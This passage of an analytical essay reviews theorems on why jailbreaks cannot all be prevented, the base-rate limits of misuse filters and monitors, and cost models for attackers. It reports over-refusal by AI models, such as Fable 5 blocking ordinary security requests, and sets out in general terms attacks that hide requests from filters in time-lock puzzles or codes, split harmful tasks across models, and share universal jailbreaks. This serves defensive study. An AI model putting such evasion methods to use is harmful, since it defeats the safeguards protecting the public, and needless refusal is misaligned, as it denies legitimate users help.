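With n = 10,001, ε = 0.03 and, for simplicity, a = 0, the bound depends on Φ(3), which is about 0.9987. If γ_s = 1, the attacker succeeds at least 99.87% of the time, but if γ_s is 741 or more, the guarantee falls to zero. Safety training is meant to put the model in the safe region, and 741 is not a large factor in a space of ten thousand dimensions. The theorem's name, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", therefore overstates the result. The theorem holds only for models that training has not made very safe, and it gives no reason to think that every future model will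 be like that.

Su and colleagues used their analysis to improve safety training. Compared with the standard method, theirs lowered the average attack success rate from 42% to 37% on one public collection of harmful requests and from 28% to 21% on another. These gains are modest, but they show that even under the theorem, how often attacks succeed still depends a good deal on what the developer does.

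### Filters with less computing power than the model

Neither result covers a system with an added filter, but filters may have limits of their own. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider an input filter that has much less computing power than the model it protects and no access to the model's internals. Such filters are common in practice. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

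Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles. A sender can quickly seal a message in such a puzzle, but anyone else needs a set amount of computing time to open it, however many machines they use. Cryptographers have good candidates for these puzzles, though their security rests on unproven assumptions. Suppose an attacker seals a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough computing time can open the puzzle and obey the request. A much faster filter doesn't have time to open it, and Ball and colleagues show that the filter can't even detect the puzzle.

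In symbols, for every source G of varied, innocent prompts there exist a model M′ and a source G′ of harmful prompts such that, for every filter F that runs much faster than M′,

Pr[F blocks a prompt from G] ≈ Pr[F blocks a prompt from G′]

A filter that blocks 0.05% of innocent prompts, the false positive rate Anthropic reports, would therefore block about 0.05% of these attacks. To block a larger share of the attacks, it would have to block about the same share of innocent prompts.

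The words "there exist a model" limit what the theorem proves. Ball and colleagues construct such a model, M′, by giving an ordinary model an extra routine that looks for sealed requests, opens them and carries them out. They concede that it "may exhibit contrived behavior", but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived before someone exploited them, citing the theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a fair warning, but it does not show that ordinary training produces a model like M′. The theorem matters most to an outside body, such as a regulator, that wants a single filter to work on any company's model without having to inspect the model itself. Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to the weights.

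Their results for stronger filters assume an even stranger model, one that shares a secret key with the attacker. No filter with realistic computing power can then detect the harmful prompts, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. These results cover models that somebody has sabotaged or that conspire with their users, but not a user tricking a model that its developer trained in good faith.

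Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters that holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For any model, they construct another that produces outputs harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can tell these outputs from the original model's. Evaluating that measure may take far more computing power than the model or the filter has. Their example is a business plan that subtly steers a company towards excluding certain clients, where the damage shows only later. The theorem has little bearing on weapons instructions. The 2025 proof hides the harmful content in a puzzle that would take exponentially longer to solve than the model takes to run, so a user seeking such instructions couldn't read them either. Ball and colleagues also note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

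A hosted system has at least three ways around the input theorem. An output classifier reads what the model writes after solving the puzzle, when the instructions may no longer be hidden. A probe like Anthropic's reads the model's internal activations, and the theorem covers only filters that can't read them. The developer could also use a filter as powerful as the model, as OpenAI does when it has a more capable model review risky requests. However, this review helps only with requests that an earlier check has flagged. If that check can't tell an attack from an innocent prompt, it will flag attacks no more often than innocent prompts.

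Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024), in *Jailbreak Paradox*, make a broader claim about weak guards: a weaker model can never detect all the jailbreaks of a stronger one. By "stronger" they mean at least as good at every task and better at one or more. The proof places the jailbreak within a task at which the guard is worse, so that the guard cannot classify it with confidence. But the guard can still refuse any request it cannot classify with confidence, although it will then refuse harmless requests of that kind too.

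### Questions no algorithm can answer

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, look for limits that more computing power would not remove. They consider filters that judge text by its meaning, and their first argument concerns requests for computer programs. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that if some programs have a certain property in their behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

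For example, we can take any harmless program A and add a step that deletes the user's files when A finishes. The combined program does damage only if A finishes. We could therefore use a perfect detector of damaging programs to determine whether any program will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Fred Cohen later proved a similar result about computer viruses. If harmful programs are undecidable in this sense, so is the wider set of harmful texts that includes them.

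Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because it assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length. They argue that it still explains why checking a program's behaviour is so hard in practice. That is reasonable, but the theorem only rules out a filter that blocks every damaging program and allows every harmless one. A filter that refuses every program it can't verify will never let a damaging one through, but it will also refuse many harmless ones, and the theorem does not establish how many.

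Their second argument does hold for texts of limited length. Suppose the library's chatbot and a reader share a code in which "the weather is fine" means "the butler did it". A filter that forbids the second sentence should forbid the first as well, since both tell this reader the same thing. Now let the model follow any reversible code, and let the filter have no idea which code the reader knows. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the set of permitted texts P must then satisfy

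P = ∅ or P = every text of up to n tokens

so that the filter has to forbid everything or allow everything.

The proof is by contradiction. If some texts are permitted and others are forbidden, we can choose equally many of each and pair them off. This pairing is a code in which each chosen permitted text stands for a forbidden one. The filter must then forbid the chosen permitted texts, which is a contradiction.

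This is correct, but it assumes a very capable attacker and a very weak filter. The attacker would have to know which texts the filter permits in order to disguise forbidden answers as permitted ones, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually don't. Without that knowledge, the attacker would have to rely on a general code, whose output may not look like ordinary prose. A system that is allowed to refuse can withhold text it can't read, though this would also affect people with honest reasons for wanting such text. The attacker also has to explain the code to the model. A classifier that sees the whole exchange may see the explanation, although Glukhov and colleagues point out that users could make it very complicated.

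They also describe how a user can assemble harmful work from harmless pieces, which a filter can't catch by judging each text separately. *LLM Censorship* (2023), the first version of the paper, concludes that developers should treat filtering as a computer security problem instead of expecting better language models to solve it. The 2024 version suggests access controls and checks for fixed patterns in the text. A program can verify such a pattern with certainty, but the pattern is only a rough substitute for the meaning the developer cares about.

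In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, claims a more general result. He argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproven. He imagines a checker that accepts a statement only with a valid proof, and shows that any such checker will never accept some true statements. He concludes that any policy will let some harmful prompts through. He says his only assumption is that AI systems compute.

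The statement T in his proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a harmful prompt. Suppose a program searches through all prompts and all proofs until it finds a proof of T for some x, and then prints that x. The program needs only a fixed set of instructions plus the number n. If n is one million, writing it down takes 20 bits, so the whole program might be ten thousand bits long. If it found a proof, it would output x despite being much shorter than n bits, which contradicts T. So the program can never find a proof, even though T is true of infinitely many harmful prompts.

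The argument shows that a checker cannot always prove how complex a prompt is, but a filter doesn't need such a proof to block a harmful request. If someone asks for a nerve agent and then types a million random letters, the filter can block the message after the first line, whether or not anyone can prove that the letters have no shorter description. The conclusion about jailbreaks does not follow, because the proof does not connect being unable to prove a prompt's complexity with failing to recognise harm.

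Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has a further gap. In one of its two cases, T is false, and the proof counts the checker's failure to accept T as a success for the theorem, even though a checker should not accept a false statement. His practical advice to keep searching for new harmful prompts and updating the policy is sensible and does not depend on the theorem.

Rao and colleagues' other theorem has a similar problem. They claim that for some models no near-perfect jailbreak classifier can exist. In their proof, they take the most powerful model that can be jailbroken and suppose it has such a classifier. Attaching the classifier to the model gives a better system, which they say contradicts the choice of the most powerful one. But if the classifier is perfect, nobody can jailbreak the new system, so it can be better than the most powerful jailbreakable model without contradiction.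 Rao and colleagues label the paper a work in progress.

### Smooth defences and discrete text

Some safeguards rewrite a suspicious prompt before the model sees it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a defence cannot both leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every dangerous prompt safe if it is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites.

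To see why, give each prompt x a danger score f(x) and call it safe if the score is below a threshold τ (tau), say 0.5. Imagine the prompts as points on a line along which the danger rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The defence D leaves alone the prompts that score 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499. Because D is continuous, it must also leave alone the prompt z that these approach, which scores exactly 0.5. So

D(z) = z and f(z) = τ

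and since 0.5 is not below 0.5, the defence has failed to make z safe.

A failure exactly at the threshold may do no harm. If the developer sets the threshold low enough, the model's worst answer at that point could be a polite refusal, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger version of the theorem shows that a whole region of prompts stays dangerous, but only where danger rises faster than the defence can reduce it. Bhatt and colleagues verified their proofs with Lean, a program that checks mathematical reasoning. This makes errors of logic very unlikely but does not show that the assumptions fit real systems.

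Those assumptions fit text poorly. The proof requires a connected space, in which one can move from any prompt to any other without a jump. Text always involves jumps, because nothing lies between "cat" and "cot". Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always fit a smooth surface through a finite set of scored prompts, and that the theorem holds for that surface. But the troublesome point z may then lie between the real prompts and match no text an attacker could type.

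They also prove a version for finite sets that doesn't need continuity. If a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all dangerous ones safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is because it rewrites a dangerous prompt as some safe prompt, which it also leaves unchanged. This is hardly a problem for a defender, since any system that refuses deliberately gives many different requests the same answer.

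Refusal also breaks the continuity assumption, because a classifier that blocks at a threshold can block one prompt and allow a nearly identical one. Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem does not cover such classifiers, output filters, human review, safety training or systems that may reject a request. These defences include almost everything that protects a leading hosted model.

Their own experiment illustrates the difference. They scored prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and arranged them on a grid, where 66 of the 82 filled cells were unsafe. With a simulated defence that could make prompts jump up to eight cells, none were unsafe. With a smooth defence that met the theorem's conditions, 68 were unsafe, including all three that the theorem predicted. But they designed the smooth defence to move prompts almost at right angles (89.5 degrees) to the direction that lowers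 danger fastest, so the result is weak evidence about what a competent smooth defence could do.

### Existence and search cost

A proof that jailbreaks can't all be prevented matters in practice to the extent that it shows an attacker can find one with a short search. Every password-protected account has some string of characters that opens it, but passwords are still useful because finding that string takes too many guesses and the website locks the account after a few wrong ones. The table shows what each result implies about the attacker's effort.

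| Result | Attacker's effort | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | A prompt whose length grows with ln(1/α) is enough | The attacker can write like the bad component |
| Su and colleagues | About 1/p calls per harmful answer | Counts only calls made after finding the jailbreak |
| Ball and colleagues, input filters | Creating an attack takes about as long as creating an innocent prompt | The model opens and obeys sealed requests |
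| Glukhov and colleagues | No bound | |
| Bhatt and colleagues | No bound on the number of attempts | The stronger version shows that a dangerous region has some size |
| Vassilev | No bound | He notes that the proof gives attackers no recipe |
| Rao and colleagues | No bound | |

The existing bounds are all upper bounds, which show that an attack needs no more than a certain amount of resources under the stated conditions. A defender would want a lower bound, a proof that every attack needs at least a certain amount, and none of these theorems provides one. In Su and colleagues' result, a threshold p of one in a thousand means the attacker needs about a thousand calls for each harmful answer, which account monitoring might well notice. But there is no known way to convert the attacker's other resource, the distance ε, into hours or dollars.

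A region that "has some size" can be far too small to find by chance. Bhatt and colleagues calculate a minimum volume for the band of prompts just below the danger threshold, and this minimum shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. If the guaranteed region has a radius of 0.01 in a ten-dimensional space of unit volume, its volume is about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰. Someone guessing at random might need about 40 billion billion attempts to hit it. Adaptive attackers such as AISI's experts do much better than random guessing, and their record is better evidence that jailbreaks will persist than any of these proofs.

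The main theorem of Ball and colleagues requires the filter to be much weaker than the model, so it does not apply to stronger filters. Glukhov and colleagues' arguments still apply when the filter does not know the user's code or has to decide a question that no algorithm can always answer. In those cases, the defender can avoid the problem by refusing when in doubt.

In these theorems, memory across sessions helps less than one might expect. Bhatt and colleagues let the defence depend on the whole history of a conversation and still find an unchanged threshold prompt at every turn. Under the assumptions of Ball and colleagues' input theorem, a record of prompts that each look innocent will also look innocent. Memory could help against a coded answer if the user explained the code in an earlier session. Its main value lies outside the theorems, because none of them includes the developer's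 ability to close an account.

Fewer of the results apply to capability removal than to any other measure. Su and colleagues assume that harmful answers survive safety training, and Vassilev limits his claim to systems that contain the undesirable information. Ball and colleagues' sealed request achieves nothing if the model doesn't know the answer. To escape Wolf and colleagues' result, removal would have to take α to zero, and coming close helps little. With β = 1, cutting α from one in a million to one in a trillion only moves the even-odds point from 14 sentences to 28. However, their formula measures bad behaviour, not knowledge. If removal leaves a model that is willing to help with a weapon but gets the chemistry wrong, the attacker can fully bring out the bad writer and still not get a working recipe.

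## Can a safeguard tell harmful requests from legitimate ones?

Several of these theorems do not apply to a filter that refuses whenever its classification is uncertain, but every needless refusal denies help to an honest user. How often the classification is uncertain depends partly on how good the filter is, which developers can improve. It also depends on the request itself, because the text often does not show what the user wants to do with the answer.

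### The same words for two purposes

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a model usually lacks the information it would need to recognise misuse. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious web page. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a document. The harm lies in the linked page, which the model isn't shown, so the model can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write legitimate ones.

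Even a better model cannot separate harmful requests from legitimate ones by their text when the text is identical. Suppose 1,000 people send exactly the same request to find flaws in a piece of software, and ten of them are criminals. A filter that reads only the text cannot tell them apart. If it refuses the request, it turns away 990 honest people, and if it answers, it helps ten criminals.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in scanners that check incoming email. They make an exception for material that is harmful whoever requests it, such as sexual images of children. They first made the same exception for nude images created without the subject's consent, but corrected this because a model can't determine whether the subject agreed. They still think refusing to generate any nudes is a reasonable tradeoff, unlike refusing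 to write any emails. So a filter can be worth having even when it can't detect the user's purpose, if blanket refusal does little harm. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to their essay, likewise argues that only some safety measures make sense at the model level.

Refusing all cybersecurity requests would block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic divides the cyber requests that Fable 5 receives into four groups, two of which are "dual use", meaning useful for both attack and defence.

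| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, patching, analysing logs | Allow, apart from errors |

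Penetration testers are paid to break into their clients' systems, so their requests closely resemble those of attackers. Even the techniques Anthropic prohibits include some that defenders use regularly, such as evading antivirus software. Anthropic blocks these regardless of the requester's purpose because, overall, they help attackers far more than defenders.

Biological weapons are probably an easier case for a filter. Many people write exploits for a living, but very few have a good reason to ask how to turn a pathogen into a weapon, so the request itself is strong evidence of bad intent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary biology, such as how to keep cells alive in the laboratory. They say a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping. That is true, but a filter can still prevent the harm by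 blocking a single step, if the attacker can't complete that step without help.

When it released Fable 5, Anthropic said it had to be "overly conservative" and block most queries tied to biology work (quoted in *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, 2026). Requests about the final steps towards a weapon may be easy to recognise, but a model this capable could also help with the ordinary-looking research that comes before them.

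### When one request in 100,000 is harmful

Even a very accurate filter will flag more legitimate requests than harmful ones if harmful requests are rare enough. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that misuse is rare in the real world but not in the benchmarks built to study it.

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of ten million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. When it flags a request, it is therefore right only about 1% of the time. In general,

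share of flags that are correct = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false positive rate. Raising r from 99% to 100% makes almost no difference. Halving f to 0.05% roughly doubles the share of correct flags, to 2%. For half of the flags to be correct, f would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

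Such a flag is still informative, since it raises the probability of harm from one in 100,000 to one in 100. The developer's response should depend on how serious a mistake would be.

Automatic blocking refuses about 100 honest requests for each harmful one. This is worthwhile if answering the harmful request would on average do more than 100 times as much damage as refusing an honest one. Detailed help with a pathogen easily passes that test. Help with scanning a public network may not, especially if free tools do the same job.

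Human review is more accurate but expensive. If the ten million requests arrive in one day and each flag takes five minutes to review, the developer needs about 105 people working eight-hour shifts. Each reviews 96 flags a day and finds about one harmful request, so reviewers can easily start dismissing flags out of habit.

Bans require much stronger evidence than a single flag. If a safeguard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a person who sends 1,000 of them a year has a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999^1000). If the developer waits for five flags and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful ban falls to about 0.4%. But the errors probably aren't independent, because the same people keep asking the same kinds of question, so a virologist or penetration tester could get five false flags in an afternoon.

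A second check can help a great deal. Suppose it confirms 99% of the harmful requests it sees and only 1% of the false alarms. It would then confirm about 98 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so about half of its decisions to block would be right. This is one advantage of screening in stages, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. But the second check must detect something the first one missed. If a tester's request is identical to one a criminal would type, rereading it will not help, but checking the account's history might. Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse is far easier to detect afterwards because an investigator can look at hundreds of queries instead of one.

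### Harmful work in harmless parts

A request can also look harmless because it is only one part of a harmful project. In January 2025, a man detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that he had asked ChatGPT about the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Few people would want a chatbot to refuse either question.

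An attacker can get around refusals without a jailbreak by splitting a task between models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had a strong model do the difficult but innocent part of a task and a weaker, more compliant model do the easy but malicious part. One test asked for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, although Claude 3 Opus produced nothing harmful.

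The gain depended on which weaker model was used. Mixtral 8x7B alone succeeded in 25% of cases, and adding Opus raised this only to 31%. These models are old and another AI model graded the code, so the exact figures matter less than the conclusion that one model refusing every harmful request would not have stopped the misuse.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, describe the person behind such a project as an "inferential adversary". A conventional jailbreaker wants the model to produce a forbidden text, so one can judge success by reading the output. An inferential adversary wants to know the answer to a forbidden question and can work it out from permitted answers. Glukhov and colleagues therefore measure how much the exchange changes what the attacker believes:

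leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

Here p is the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer. If p rises from 25% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 3.6, or about 1.15. If p rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the leakage is about 0.02, because the attacker still considers the correct answer very unlikely.

In a test on hazardous biology questions, splitting a request into parts produced an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak. It also triggered the filters less often (0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15). On chemistry questions with the same attacking model, the difference in leakage was not statistically significant.

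Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that guarantees a limit on leakage must make the model less useful to honest users. One defence they analyse withholds answers at random, more often when an answer could reveal more. Honest users lose those answers too, because the facts that would help the attacker are often the ones a student wants to learn.

The defender can also judge the parts of a split-up request together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's history and judges them as a group. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. With one model as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 when classifying single prompts to 0.86 when classifying users. With a smaller model trained on similar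 attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False positives still increased significantly when the attacker also used the account for ordinary things.

An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. When enough suspicion builds up in a group, a language model reads the requests together. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns and wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate.

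That is a real improvement, but not nearly enough for automatic blocking when attacks are rare. With one campaign per 100,000 harmless conversations, the monitor would refuse about 2,200 harmless conversations for each campaign it caught. Its advantage over ordinary monitoring also narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and the researchers say the method "does not solve" the problem. The method may be more useful for choosing what to investigate. Anthropic, for example, uncovered an espionage operation against thirty targets by connecting evidence from separate sessions. The monitor also caught people developing ordinary jailbreaks, because they reused variants of the same attack under different accounts.

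Timing is another weakness. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Their proposed monitors recognised split tasks well, with an AUC of 0.95. But all the monitors did poorly when they were scored on whether their first warning came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the attack was complete. An earlier warning interrupts work that may be legitimate, while a later one can justify a ban but comes too late to stop data from being stolen.

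None of these monitors can see work the attacker does elsewhere. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the company running the strong model would have seen only requests for ordinary code.

### What legitimate users pay

FORTRESS, the Scale AI test that pairs hostile prompts with harmless ones, has 500 pairs in its public set. Experts wrote the hostile prompts, each with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the tested model's answer contains usable help. Three AI models vote on the questions, and the risk score is the average percentage of "yes" verdicts. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the tested model refuses.

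| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.68 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

The models at the two extremes show the expected trade-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped least with harmful requests but refused a fifth of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 refused almost nothing. But Claude 4 Opus did better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both scores, so a developer can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other. All six models are now old. Some newer models have risk scores below 10, but the leaderboard has no over-refusal scores for them, so we can't tell whether they distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones better or just refuse more.

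FORTRESS also leaves out the hardest cases, in which people with legitimate and harmful purposes send identical requests. Its paired prompts differ in what they ask for. A harmful prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a crime, while the harmless version asks for the crime's history, so a careful reader can tell them apart from the text. If a security tester and a burglar send the same request, nobody can score the answer as right or wrong without first specifying who is asking.

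When Fable 5 was released, security researchers complained that legitimate requests triggered its safeguards. According to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said the model rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, who works at an AI security start-up, found that just asking for "secure code" got a user moved to the older model. According to AIChief's *Security researchers raise alarms over Anthropic Fable's guardrails*, he suspected that the filter was reacting to keywords but called the problem understandable at this early stage.

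These anecdotes do not give us an error rate. Even an overall rate could hide the problem, because the errors fall mostly on a few professions. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 5,000 of ten million requests, or 0.05%. If all 5,000 come from security researchers, who send 50,000 of the ten million, the filter blocks a tenth of what they send while almost nobody else notices.

Anthropic knew that the wide safety margin would frustrate people, but argues that it catches more harmful requests and let the company offer the model's other abilities to everyone. The margin also helps protect against minor jailbreaks, and the fallback to an older model makes each false positive less disruptive. After the dispute over Fable 5 in June, Anthropic added another classifier, which it admits flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

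Anthropic also tried a narrower filter that users could not see, which covered requests about developing advanced language models, not weapons or hacking. In a statement reproduced by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the company said that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and have very few false positives. After users objected to the secrecy, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers.

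The case for a wide margin is strongest in biology, where one missed request could contribute to a pandemic. It is weaker for low-risk cyber work, much of which Anthropic blocks even though it does not consider the category highly concerning. Over-blocking there can also make systems less secure. If a hospital's security team can't get help finding a flaw in its own software, the flaw may go unfixed until a criminal finds it.

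## Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

No filter can sort every request correctly, so some harmful ones will get through. A safeguard could still prevent most misuse if getting past it takes so much money, time and risk that few people succeed before the developer catches them.

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris made an early case for this in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. They thought a company could manage the danger even if its models were no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4, because a would-be bioterrorist probably needs answers to hundreds of questions and the company needs to catch only one. In their plan, customers who want help with biology show a passport and pay perhaps five times the usual price. Several AI monitors score each exchange, and human experts read the most suspicious ones. The company closes the account of anyone they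 catch and reports that person to the FBI.

Suppose the experts read the most suspicious 0.1% of exchanges, and this catches a skilled attacker's dangerous query only 5% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 such queries would still be caught with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. But if 200 people tried, about one would succeed. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore suggest that the company close the service or tighten its checks once more than three investigations into suspected bioweapons are open. At these odds, the company would usually reach that threshold before an attacker succeeded.

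The result depends heavily on how many queries the attacker needs. If 30 good answers are enough, the chance of catching the attacker falls to 79%, and if ten are enough, it falls to 40%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubt that so few answers would help much, but admit that their conclusion might depend on this.

The calculation also assumes that each query has an independent 5% chance of being detected. Suppose instead that half the attackers have a method the monitors never detect, while the monitors detect 10% of the other half's queries. The average detection rate is still 5%, but half the attackers now finish undetected.

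Anthropic takes a similar position in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026). The company says it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect and shut down any that succeed. It also expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic wrote this on the day it had to withdraw the model, so it had an obvious interest in arguing that one narrow jailbreak was not a failure. But the strategy also had a downside for the company, since it required business customers to let Anthropic store their data for 30 days.

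### A simple cost model

Suppose an attacker has to send k suspicious queries to find a jailbreak. Each leads to a ban with probability q, and a new account costs a. Then

cost in accounts ≈ k × q × a

As an illustration, if an attacker makes 10,000 queries and each has a 5% chance of getting the account banned, the attacker loses about 500 accounts. Replacing them costs $10,000 at $20 per account, or $500,000 at $1,000 per account. A developer can therefore raise the cost of an attack without improving its filter, for example by checking identities so that new accounts are harder to get.

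Whether $10,000 is a lot depends on the attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Such a novice could pay for the first search but not the second.

The formula leaves out the attacker's working time, computing costs and risk of prison. It also leaves out some ways to save money. An attacker can practise on a copy of the defences built from open-weight models, then send only the most promising attempts to the real system. Stolen accounts may cost almost nothing. And q may fall as the attacker learns what triggers a ban.

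Clymer and colleagues measure how much time an attack takes. Red team members record how long they need to get each harmful request answered. The developer tells testers when they would have been banned but lets them continue, since a real ban would interrupt their work. For each such ban, it adds to the tester's recorded time the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

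The developer then compares an attacker's progress with and without safeguards:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Here p is the chance of causing the harm after a given time, r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number per day that an unguarded model would answer, and E(r) is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards. Suppose a project needs 90 answers (r = 90) and an unguarded model would give three a day (Q = 3). Without safeguards, the attacker would reach a certain chance of success in 30 days. If evasion adds 60 days (E(r) = 60), reaching the same chance takes 90 days. If 20 in every 100 attackers would persist for 30 days but only four would persist for 90, the safeguards stop 80% of the attackers who would otherwise have reached that chance.

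In this model, safeguards delay an attacker enough if they waste more time than the AI saves. If the attacker could learn the same things from books in 80 days, using the guarded AI is slower than using no AI. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also assumes that the AI changes only how long the attacker takes, but an attacker who could never have learned the material from books would still gain from a slow AI.

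### When one search serves many attackers

These calculations assume that every attacker pays for their own search. But if 1,000 people split the $500,000 cost of finding a universal jailbreak, each pays only $500. If a hobbyist finds one and publishes it, attackers pay nothing for it. Clymer and colleagues expect many of the people who find and share jailbreaks to have no wish to cause harm themselves.

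Users of a shared jailbreak may still face bans. If each account costs $1,000 and each query has a 5% chance of triggering a ban, 100 queries cost about $5,000 in lost accounts. However, a jailbreak that also hides the conversation from the monitors brings this cost close to zero. The cost of misuse therefore depends on whether monitoring can catch people using a working jailbreak, as well as people searching for one.

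Old jailbreaks can also work on new models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, an AI security vendor, worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The company counted 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. This suggests that most old techniques stop working, though Fable 5's suspension cut testing short. We can also infer little from a vendor's count about how much harm each jailbreak would allow.

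Automation also threatens the cost model, as AISI's automated method for generating universal jailbreaks shows. But automation replaces labour with computing and often requires more queries, so the cost of replacing banned accounts can cancel the savings. For example, an expert might need 100 hours at $100 an hour and send 1,000 queries, while a program needs no labour but sends 50,000. If each query carries a 5% chance of a ban and accounts cost $20, the expert's search costs $11,000 and the program's $50,000. If accounts cost $1, the expert's search costs about $10,000 and the program's only $2,500. Automation makes this attack cheaper only if accounts are cheap or the program can do most of its searching where the developer can't see it.

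### When layers fail together

Developers also hope to raise the cost by adding layers. But multiplying the layers' miss rates, as in the Swiss cheese example, is valid only if their failures are unrelated. As *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* sets out, the share of attacks that gets past two layers is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures. With miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. So 5.5% of attacks get through instead of the 1% that independent layers would allow, and the attacker needs about 18 attempts on average instead of 100. The second layer is still useful, since it stops 45% of what the first one misses. If the layers were independent, it would stop 90%.

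A correlation like this can arise even if the layers share no flaw. Suppose one attack in ten is ingenious, and each layer misses 73% of the ingenious attacks but only 3% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall, and about 5.4% get past both. An attacker who has learned to produce only ingenious attacks gets past both 53% of the time.

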